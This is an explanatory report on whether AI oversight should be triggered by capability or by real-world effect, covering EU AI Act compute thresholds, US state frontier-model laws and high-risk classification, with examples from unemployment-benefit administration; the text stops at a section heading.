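# Which AI systems should fall under oversight: capability or real-world effect as the criterion

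## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place some AI systems under oversight and exempt most others. Oversight means the legal or institutional duties attached to a system, such as testing, documentation, human review, notice to the people affected and incident reporting. The European Commission cites an estimate, made during the drafting of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, that 85% of AI systems would carry no duties under it. Lawmakers need a criterion for choosing which systems get these duties. One candidate is capability, meaning how much a system can do across many tasks. The other is real-world effect, meaning how directly and strongly a system's outputs change what happens to people.

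An office that pays unemployment benefit might buy access to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use it in four ways. A case handler who is unsure of a rule asks the model for the relevant passages and an explanation. Another has it summarize a claimant's eighty-page file on one page. A third, who has already decided to refuse a claim, has it draft the decision letter. The office also lets the model decide a batch of simple claims, and its output goes straight to the payment system without anyone opening the files. The model has the same training and abilities in all four uses, but the possible consequences for the claimant differ greatly. A clumsy sentence in the letter does her no harm if the case handler fixes it before posting, while a wrong refusal in the automated batch may leave her unable to pay the month's rent.

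Most of this already happens somewhere. Nava PBC, an American company, developed a chatbot that explains benefit programme rules to caseworkers in plain language. Staff at Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, can use Microsoft's Copilot to write texts, find information and condense documents. According to Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence*, some of the agency's staff use generative AI for first drafts and summaries in its communications.

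Nevada's plan goes further. The state's employment agency was about to introduce a tool for unemployment appeals in 2026, The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals*. The tool processes the hearing record, checks it against state law and produces a ruling, which the referee who held the hearing must sign. Officials stress that a human makes the final decision, but what the referee does before signing determines whether the tool only drafts the ruling or in effect decides the appeal.

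### Who carries the duties, and for what

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

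The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. According to the European Commission, the provider must manage the system's risks, maintain the quality of its data, make it keep logs, design it so that people can supervise it, and put it through a formal check of all this before release. The provider also registers the system in an EU database. The deployer must assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it. After a postponement in 2026, these rules start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefit decisions, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

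A deployer can become a provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe three ways this can happen: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the benefits office bought its model as a writing assistant, under instructions that clearly ruled out decisions on claims, and then used it to decide them. The office would have changed the system's intended purpose and would take on the provider's duties.

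The words "has one developed" are harder to apply. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it is an open question how much control a body must have over outsourced development before it counts as the provider. This matters in practice for public agencies, which routinely commission software.

Oversight duties can apply to a model or to a system. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product that someone builds on it for people to use. Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added.

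Nevada's appeals tool illustrates the distinction. Gizmodo reported in *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that the state would use a Google cloud service to connect an existing model to a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, rather than train a new one. The software retrieves passages from the database and passes them to the model along with the case, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Nevada Independent reported that in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said that both problems had since been fixed. The second problem looks like a fault in the system around the model, which a test of the model alone would probably not have found.

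### The two criteria

A capability criterion brings AI under oversight because of what it can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. An effect criterion brings AI under oversight because of what its outputs do to people or the world in a given use. Capability is most naturally a property of the model, and effect a property of a system deployed in a particular setting.

A capability criterion would cover either all four of the benefits office's uses or none of them, depending on whether the model exceeds the capability threshold. Regulators can determine that before the office buys anything, often from the amount of computation used to train the model. An effect criterion can treat the uses differently. It might cover the automated decisions and exclude the rule search, while the summaries would be open to dispute. But applying it requires someone to know what the office is doing with the model.

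"Capability" here means the range of tasks a system can perform. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only detects fraud has little capability in this sense, even if it detects fraud better than any human investigator.

EU law uses both criteria. According to the European Parliament, the law regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose in use.

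The two criteria pick out different systems, so lawmakers can't simply use whichever is easier to measure. Copilot at Kela is a general tool, but when an employee uses it to tidy the notes of a staff meeting, it doesn't affect claimants' lives. A model of the same breadth would affect them directly if it were put in charge of claims.

Narrow tools vary just as widely in their effects. A credit score is a number that a program computes from data such as income and payment history. The program can't write a sentence or answer a question, but if a lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, a low score is enough to deny someone a loan. The European Commission's draft examples, *Essential Services*, include a score that a credit agency calculates and passes on to others, who use it to decide about housing, health care or a telephone contract.

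In 2013, Michigan introduced a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000 (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). No test of general capability would have singled out that model for oversight.

Kela's tool for preparing the attachments people send in is near the harmless end of the range. It identifies the type of document, converts the file, turns colour images black and white, and rotates pages that are upside down. A wrongly labelled medical certificate could still delay a claim, but that would be far less serious than what happened in Michigan.

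How capable a system is and how much it affects people are related, but knowing one does not settle the other. A broad model can be used for more kinds of work than a narrow one, including work its provider never planned for, and some of that work will directly affect people. The European Commission's draft guidelines partly account for this. Under them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests they are allowed.

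### The four parts of real-world effect

"Real-world effect" is too vague to base a rule on. It covers at least four quantities: the number of steps between output and consequence, the share of decisions that the tool changes, the severity of the outcome, and the number of people reached. Article 7 of the AI Act lists what the Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk category. That list includes rough counterparts to three of these quantities but has no separate entry for the share of decisions changed.

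**Steps between output and consequence** are what must still happen after the tool produces its output and before anything happens to a person. *Article 7* addresses them through the system's autonomy and the possibility for a human to override it. The automated batch has practically none, while Nevada has one, the referee's signature.

In ordinary casework, many human judgements may come between a system's output and its effect on a person. Magesh and colleagues describe how an unemployment claim proceeds in the United States. The claimant explains how the job ended, and the employer gets a chance to dispute it. An adjudicator checks whether the claimant earned enough and lost the job through no fault of their own, and sends out further questions if the two accounts conflict. A determination is made only after these steps, and either side can appeal it. If software suggests one of the further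 questions, people still make several judgements before benefits are paid or denied.

A step such as staff review can protect people from some errors but not others, though. The government's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool in the British benefits system that scans incoming letters for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, for instance through financial hardship, and puts those cases on a daily list for trained staff. Staff can notice when the scanner flags a letter wrongly, but they have no chance to catch a letter it misses, because that letter never reaches the list.

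Human review also takes time, which creates pressure to rush it. Nevada officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI, and that human review could add another ten to thirty minutes. On those figures, the tool saves no time on the simplest appeals unless the referee skims. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who looked at the contract and security documents, worried that reviewers could trust the machine's decision too much.

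The **share of decisions changed** is the fraction of cases that end differently than they would have without the tool. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody sees the decision that would otherwise have been made.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring real-world effect, because equally accurate systems can have different effects depending on how people use them. Nevada's contract required its AI tool to produce rulings that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. If referees catch every mistake and would have reached the other nine rulings anyway, the tool changes no outcomes. If they sign whatever it produces, up to one ruling in ten could be wrong because of it.

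Magesh and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with Colorado's unemployment office. Their system used language models to suggest topics for follow-up and draft questions for claimants and employers. A quality-assurance team scored questions written for real past claims by adjudicators using the system, adjudicators working without it, and the model alone. The adjudicators liked the system, and their work with it was much better than the historical record. But it was no better or faster than the work of colleagues who did the same exercise unaided. An office that had only compared results before and after adopting the system would have credited the software with an improvement it did not cause.

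The one possible exception is that the system may have reduced the differences between adjudicators, which could matter a good deal to individuals. In some benefit programmes, the outcome may depend more on who gets the file than on the facts. A tool that made adjudicators more consistent would turn some refusals into approvals and some approvals into refusals while the overall approval rate stayed the same, so anyone monitoring only that rate would miss the effect.

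**Gravity of the outcome** is how much the consequence matters to the person who bears it. Several of the criteria in *Article 7* concern gravity: the intensity of the harm, how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, any imbalance of power between them and the deployer, and how easily the result can be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. Unemployment benefit scores high on most of these criteria. A claimant can't take her claim to a competing office, and even if she wins an appeal months later, she has to manage without the money until then.

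**Number of people reached.** Public benefits serve so many people that even a rare error affects a large number of them. Magesh and colleagues report that 46 million Americans relied on unemployment insurance in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Colorado records they used, which start in January 2022, contain more than 3.3 million questions about how a job ended.

If a tool reaches N cases and changes the outcome in a share d of them, it changes N × d outcomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefits office runs its summariser on 200,000 files a year, and an omission in the summary changes the decision in one file out of 200. That affects 1,000 people. Suppose the office also lets the model decide 2,000 simple claims outright, and one in ten comes out differently than it would have under a case handler. That affects 200 people. A tool that only "assists" can therefore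 affect more people than one that decides. Gravity is then the weight given to each changed outcome, since a refused claim matters more than a payment that arrives two days late.

The steps should be left out of this multiplication because more checking already lowers d, so including them would count its effect twice. They are still useful to lawmakers because an inspector can see them on an organisation chart before the tool goes live, whereas measuring d takes an experiment like the one in Colorado. Magesh and colleagues describe their experiment as the first comprehensive test environment for AI in benefits administration, which suggests that most offices using such tools do not know their own d.

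## Capability as the criterion: training compute, model tests and generality

An office can find out how many decisions a tool changes only once people are using it, at least in a trial. Regulators can apply a capability criterion before training starts, because the developer already knows roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will be trained on. Most laws of this kind rely on that knowledge, using training compute as a proxy for what the model can do, and capability as a proxy for the harm it might cause. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, which compares American and European attempts to define the most advanced models, argues that definitions that rely on one proxy for another tend to diverge from their purpose.

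### From parameters and tokens to a number

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives the usual estimate of training compute:

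C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their P should count only that fraction.

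Take two dense models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's strictest rules for models start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The 405-billion-parameter model is well above that threshold and the 70-billion-parameter model is below it. The smaller model would cross the threshold with no added parameters if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

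A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One model in the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Only the smaller model exceeds the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

Developers can also work out training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission does this for a language model with about a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time at half the peak speed, and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

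Either way, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. This makes no difference to the two models above, but a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The Commission also decided which computation counts toward the 10^25 line. A developer must add up the computation used for pre-training (the long run that builds a model's general abilities), later fine-tuning, and generating any artificial training data that isn't public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count, and neither does training the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one.

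### The EU's two thresholds

The Act defines general-purpose models by their generality, but the Commission decided that it couldn't list every ability such a model must have. Its non-binding guidelines instead treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines include language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which the Commission thinks gives them a wider range of abilities than any other type of output.

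A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties.

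The higher threshold, in *Article 51* of the Act, applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does when its training computation is "greater than 10^25" FLOP. The 2026 amendment left that number unchanged.

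The compute threshold is fixed, but the Commission expects the level of capability it stands for to rise over time, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, which can be before training ends. The provider may use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk and not as a reason to drop the classification. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

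The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and the size of the data set, but also the model's reach, for instance whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. So even the capability part of the Act takes some account of real-world effect.

These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

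### Thresholds in the United States

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also contained a definition based on ability, which covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons, and models that someone could easily modify to reach that level. As in the EU, safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. But for the reporting duty, the compute figures applied until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions.

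California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how the choice between "or" and "and" can change which models a law covers. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, *or* with enough computation to match the performance of such a model from 2024. A model that reached the same performance with less computation would still have been covered. In the final version, legislators dropped the performance clause and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. As computation became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more and more models.

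California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

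New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

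A revenue condition spares start-ups, but revenue measures the company, not the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, advised against relying on general measures of company size. A small company can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek did in China, and a size threshold could cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem because it covers only companies that have trained a frontier model. But a small company with an equally capable model still has lighter duties than a large one.

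### Testing the model itself

Lawmakers could tie duties to what a finished model can do instead of relying on a proxy. One way to measure this is with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, so outsiders can check a developer's score.

The drawback of using test scores is that developers can forecast them but can't measure the final ones until they have trained the model. Bommasani and colleagues note that rules on training data are hard to enforce if a developer learns only after training that they apply.

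Forecasts can go badly wrong because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an almost correct sum. The article responds that a sudden jump in the score can still matter, because for many tasks only a correct result is useful.

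A legal trigger also gives developers a reason to hold down their test scores. They normally try to score as high as possible to attract customers, but a company that would face new duties above 80% may prefer to stop at 79%.

Tests for dangerous capabilities assess whether a model could help someone do a particular kind of serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. If a law is meant to prevent misuse, these tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Bommasani and colleagues compare them with the American limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory can check. But there is much less agreement on how to measure a model's usefulness to a criminal than on how to measure lead. According to the European Parliament, in October 2026 the Commission had still not asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models and was instead pointing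 providers to a voluntary code of practice.

Few people can run such tests well. Developers, government institutes and a handful of non-profits do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. More than 100 of them were technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. At the time, developers mostly took part by choice and had considerable control over the terms, so evaluators had reason to worry that they could lose access to the next model if their findings were harsh. The EU can now demand access, but its evaluation unit had a staff of 36 when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

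Lawmakers could also compare a model's performance with that of other models. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a model to outperform every model that has been widely available for at least twelve months. Anyone with a good collection of benchmark scores can apply either definition, and nobody has to update a numerical threshold. But if progress stalled, hardly any new model would beat last year's best, and the Forum's definition would cover almost no models.

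How far a model trails the leading models is also a poor measure of its danger. Suppose a model can help an amateur attack a power grid. Two years later it may be too far behind the newest models to count as frontier, but it will be just as dangerous unless the grid's operators have improved their defences.

The remaining alternative is generality, which measures a model's breadth rather than its skill at any one task. The EU's experience suggests that generality doesn't work well alone. Providers have to judge their own models first, and the Commission wanted a test they could easily check, so it went back to compute and used generality to decide the exceptions.

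### Where compute goes wrong

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a somewhat old estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, developers could match the capability of a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 with only about 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, well below the threshold.

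Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. He also cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

If the EU wants its compute threshold to cover only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold as leading developers use more computation. Covering every model with a certain dangerous ability instead requires lowering it as that ability takes less computation to achieve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the first aim. But a cyberattack on a hospital does just as much harm if the model involved is two years behind the best.

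A further problem is the computation a model uses when it answers. A model can reason at length before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, and both can improve the result without more training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, but none of the thresholds he reviews covers computation used to produce answers.

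If a model can do much more when its user pays for longer reasoning, or when a company connects it to software tools and a memory, then part of its capability depends on how people deploy it. This is awkward for the capability criterion as a whole, because its appeal is that capability belongs to the model and regulators can therefore assess it once.

Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a developer trains the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and distils the 70-billion one from it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model don't count towards the smaller model's total. The compute used to generate artificial data for the distillation does count, unless the data is public, but this may be a small addition. The smaller model could therefore stay below 10^25 FLOP with some of the abilities of a model far above it.

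Narrow models can be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. One trained on biological data might help to design a pathogen and still fail any test of general ability. Executive Order 14110 therefore set the compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. This approach works for dangers that lawmakers have already thought of, but they would need a separate threshold for each new one.

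Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the EU's compute threshold may miss smaller systems that are deeply built into critical infrastructure, and catch large models that hardly anyone uses. A better estimate of capability would not answer their objection, which is that capability is the wrong thing to measure.

### Compute as a first filter

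Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as a filter that should lead to further scrutiny, and recommends a way to update it. It argues that training compute rises with capability, that nobody can train an advanced model without it, and that developers can quantify it in advance. Because large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic, but they too think that compute may work best as a first screen that takes little effort. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and the most suitable option for now.

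The defence works well for models that a threshold catches by mistake. Their providers have to do some paperwork, and in the EU they can avoid the additional duties by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The defence works less well for models that a threshold misses, because they never receive closer study. More efficient training, longer reasoning and distillation all produce such misses.

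The EU's power to designate models is meant to fill that gap. It makes the European rule more robust than a numerical threshold alone, which can't cover such a model until the number is changed. But someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it, and with 36 people in the evaluation unit, the Commission will probably have to rely heavily on alerts from its scientific panel and on published test results.

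Defenders also say that authorities can verify compute after training, which is possible in principle because cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. But those records don't cover a developer's own data centre, and no cloud company can add up what a customer has used elsewhere. In his study of hardware, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

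A first filter needs to be easy to apply, available early and hard to dispute, and no other test does as well as training compute on all three. Benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests give better information about a model, but they come later and take more work. It makes sense to use them on models above a compute threshold, as long as regulators can also add models that the threshold misses.

### The benefits office under a capability criterion

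Suppose the benefits office from the previous section uses the 405-billion-parameter model. The model's provider, not the office, must evaluate the model, look for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties are the same for all four of the office's uses. The provider must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, which could indirectly benefit the office by helping its supplier judge whether the model is fit to summarize claimants' files.

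Training the model further on the office's own files would not change this. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on roughly five trillion tokens. 200,000 files of eighty pages each would contain only around ten billion tokens.

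If the office switches to the 70-billion-parameter model to save money, the additional duties for systemic risk no longer apply to any of the four uses, unless the Commission has designated that model. This hardly matters for the rule search. In the automated batch, each wrong refusal does as much harm as before, and there will be more of them if the cheaper model makes more mistakes.

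## Intended use as the criterion: the EU's high-risk list and its exemptions

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on intended purpose, so they can treat the benefits office's four uses of one model differently. But the provider has to classify a system before selling it or putting it into service, when its outputs have not yet affected anyone. Intended purpose is therefore a proxy for effect, much as training compute is a proxy for capability.

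Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for explaining the test in Article 6 of the Act. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) mentions no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the rules take effect. The guidelines will not be binding, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

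The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for most of the uses discussed here by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

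### From software to a listed purpose

A provider can work through Article 6 in four steps:

1. Check whether the product is an AI system as the Act defines it.
2. Check whether its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. If not, this part of Article 6 doesn't apply.
3. Check whether it profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk and no exemption is available.
4. Check whether one of four exemptions applies. If none does, it is high-risk.

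The Act's use-based test applies only to software that meets its technical definition of an AI system, which "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission points out that some automated decision-making software falls outside this definition. A spreadsheet that subtracts a claimant's wages from her benefit, using a formula an official wrote, probably falls outside it. If the formula is wrong, she loses as much money as she would if an AI system made the same mistake.

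Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it, but an authority can't treat an unlisted use as high-risk just because it looks dangerous.

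One entry on the list covers evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, and granting or refusing them. The benefits office's automated batch clearly falls under this entry. A chatbot that tells visitors when the office opens belongs to the same broad area, but its purpose is not on the list.

The wording of an entry can matter more than the consequences for the person concerned. The entry on credit scoring covers the evaluation of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. In the European Commission's reading, this excludes systems that assess a company's balance sheet. It also excludes systems that assess the owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. These systems stay outside the entry even though the owner could lose her livelihood if the lender refuses.

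Where the list covers a use by public authorities, it also covers private firms acting on their behalf, so a benefits office can't avoid the rules by paying a contractor to assess claims with AI. But an accounting firm that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on its own behalf, so its system doesn't count as a law-enforcement system.

The Act has a separate route for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system is high-risk on this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Under the 2026 amendment, features that only add convenience or improve performance are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Classification on this route therefore depends partly on the effects of failure. The four exemptions do not apply to this route.

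### Profiling

A system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people. The definition of profiling comes from EU data protection law and covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. AI systems always involve automated processing, so the provider has to examine whether the system uses personal data and whether it aims to evaluate something about a person.

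The Commission says that sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them. Customs software is also not profiling when it uses container number, route and payment method to assess the risk that goods break import rules. A model like the one Michigan used to identify fraudulent unemployment claims does profile people, because it judges how a claimant has behaved. An EU office that used such a model to decide who was eligible for benefits could not claim an exemption.

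Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A music service may profile its listeners' tastes in great detail, but recommending songs is not on the list.

### The four exemptions

If a system has a listed purpose but does not profile people, its provider can claim the exemption in Article 6(3). To do so, the provider must show that the system fits at least one of four descriptions.

The exemption for **a narrow procedural task** covers software that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for, since it uses information already on the form and makes no judgement about the child. Kela's tool for attachments, which identifies document types and turns pages the right way up, would probably qualify too. The exemption doesn't cover software that ranks documents by value or labels some of them "less useful", because this can shape the assessment. In the Commission's visa-file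 example, the software also must not hide documents or suggest next steps.

An AI system can be exempt if it is intended to improve work that a person has already finished. An example is software that converts an official's written decision into a format that a blind claimant can have read aloud, since the decision was complete and the software doesn't alter it. The Commission notes that legislators chose the word "improve" rather than "review". Exempt software may point out a contradiction in a finished decision, but it may not replace the decision with a substantially different one.

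The Commission adds that an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. For example, software that flags an official's miscalculation of a payment could be exempt, but software that corrects the amount probably could not be, even if the correction favours the claimant.

One exemption covers software that detects patterns in decisions. A program might compare a teacher's latest grades with her earlier ones and report that she has marked one class unusually harshly. This exemption allows software a larger role than the others do, because its findings may lead someone to change a grade. The teacher must have finished grading first, and the software may not derive its own criteria from past grades and propose new marks. A person must also properly reconsider the students' work before changing any grade.

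The grading example comes from recital 53 of the Act, but it is close to profiling. The Commission treats hiring software as profiling if it evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics to find unusual decisions, and its definition of profiling mentions performance at work. A program that flags odd grades may therefore be exempt, but it may lose the exemption if it concludes that the teacher is too strict.

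Software could perform a **preparatory task** by indexing the documents in a claim file and linking the file to the claimant's earlier claims before anyone assesses the claim. This organizes the material without evaluating it. A preparatory task must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task may also take place during it. The output may be general information, such as the legal references that some search tools supply, but not a recommendation on the individual case.

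### Narrow exemptions without a test of risk

The Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of their purpose, which is to exempt systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider unsure whether sorting documents is "procedural" should therefore consider whether the sorting could affect the substance of the decision.

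But the draft does not provide for a separate assessment of how risky a system is. A system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains. If it meets none of them, it stays high-risk, even if its provider shows that it is very accurate or that few people will encounter it.

This makes the test much easier to apply. A provider can classify a system from a description of its task, without an experiment like the one in Colorado to measure how many decisions it changes. The Commission weighs the severity and reach of the harm before it adds a use to the list, and neither the provider nor the authority has to do this again for each product.

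Classification by intended use can be badly out of line with the harm a system causes. Suppose a national agency's document sorter handles a million attachments a year and misfiles one in a thousand. If one misfiled document in twenty leads to a wrong refusal, the sorter causes 50 wrong refusals a year. A small town's eligibility tool handles 300 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong, or six claims. The town's tool is subject to the full set of duties, while the national sorter is probably exempt.

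Reading the exemption narrowly doesn't solve this problem, because the sorter is procedural under almost any interpretation. An authority could argue that a tool that causes 50 refusals materially influences decisions, but only if it knew about the refusals.

### Human reviewers

Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer, such as Nevada's referee, would not by itself exempt a high-risk system, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would make little sense to let a system leave the high-risk class by meeting one of that class's requirements.

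The reviewer's role can still be evidence of what the system does. If an official has completed an assessment before the software starts, that supports exempting the software as a tool for improving finished work. Nevada's tool produces a ruling for the referee to sign, so it neither improves a finished ruling nor merely prepares the file. If the EU's rules applied in Nevada, the referee's signature would not exempt the tool.

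This rule's strength is that it classifies a system regardless of how carefully people check its output. A provider can't know before the sale how careful its customers will be, and a careful office may become careless once its caseload grows.

The rule will also cover some systems that have little effect, perhaps including the one tested in Colorado. That system suggested questions for individual claims, so in the EU its provider would struggle to show that its task was merely procedural or preparatory, even though it made the adjudicators' work no better or faster. But the test measured the quality of the adjudicators' questions, not whether claimants got their money, so it doesn't prove that the duties would be wasted on such a system.

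### Tools that work together

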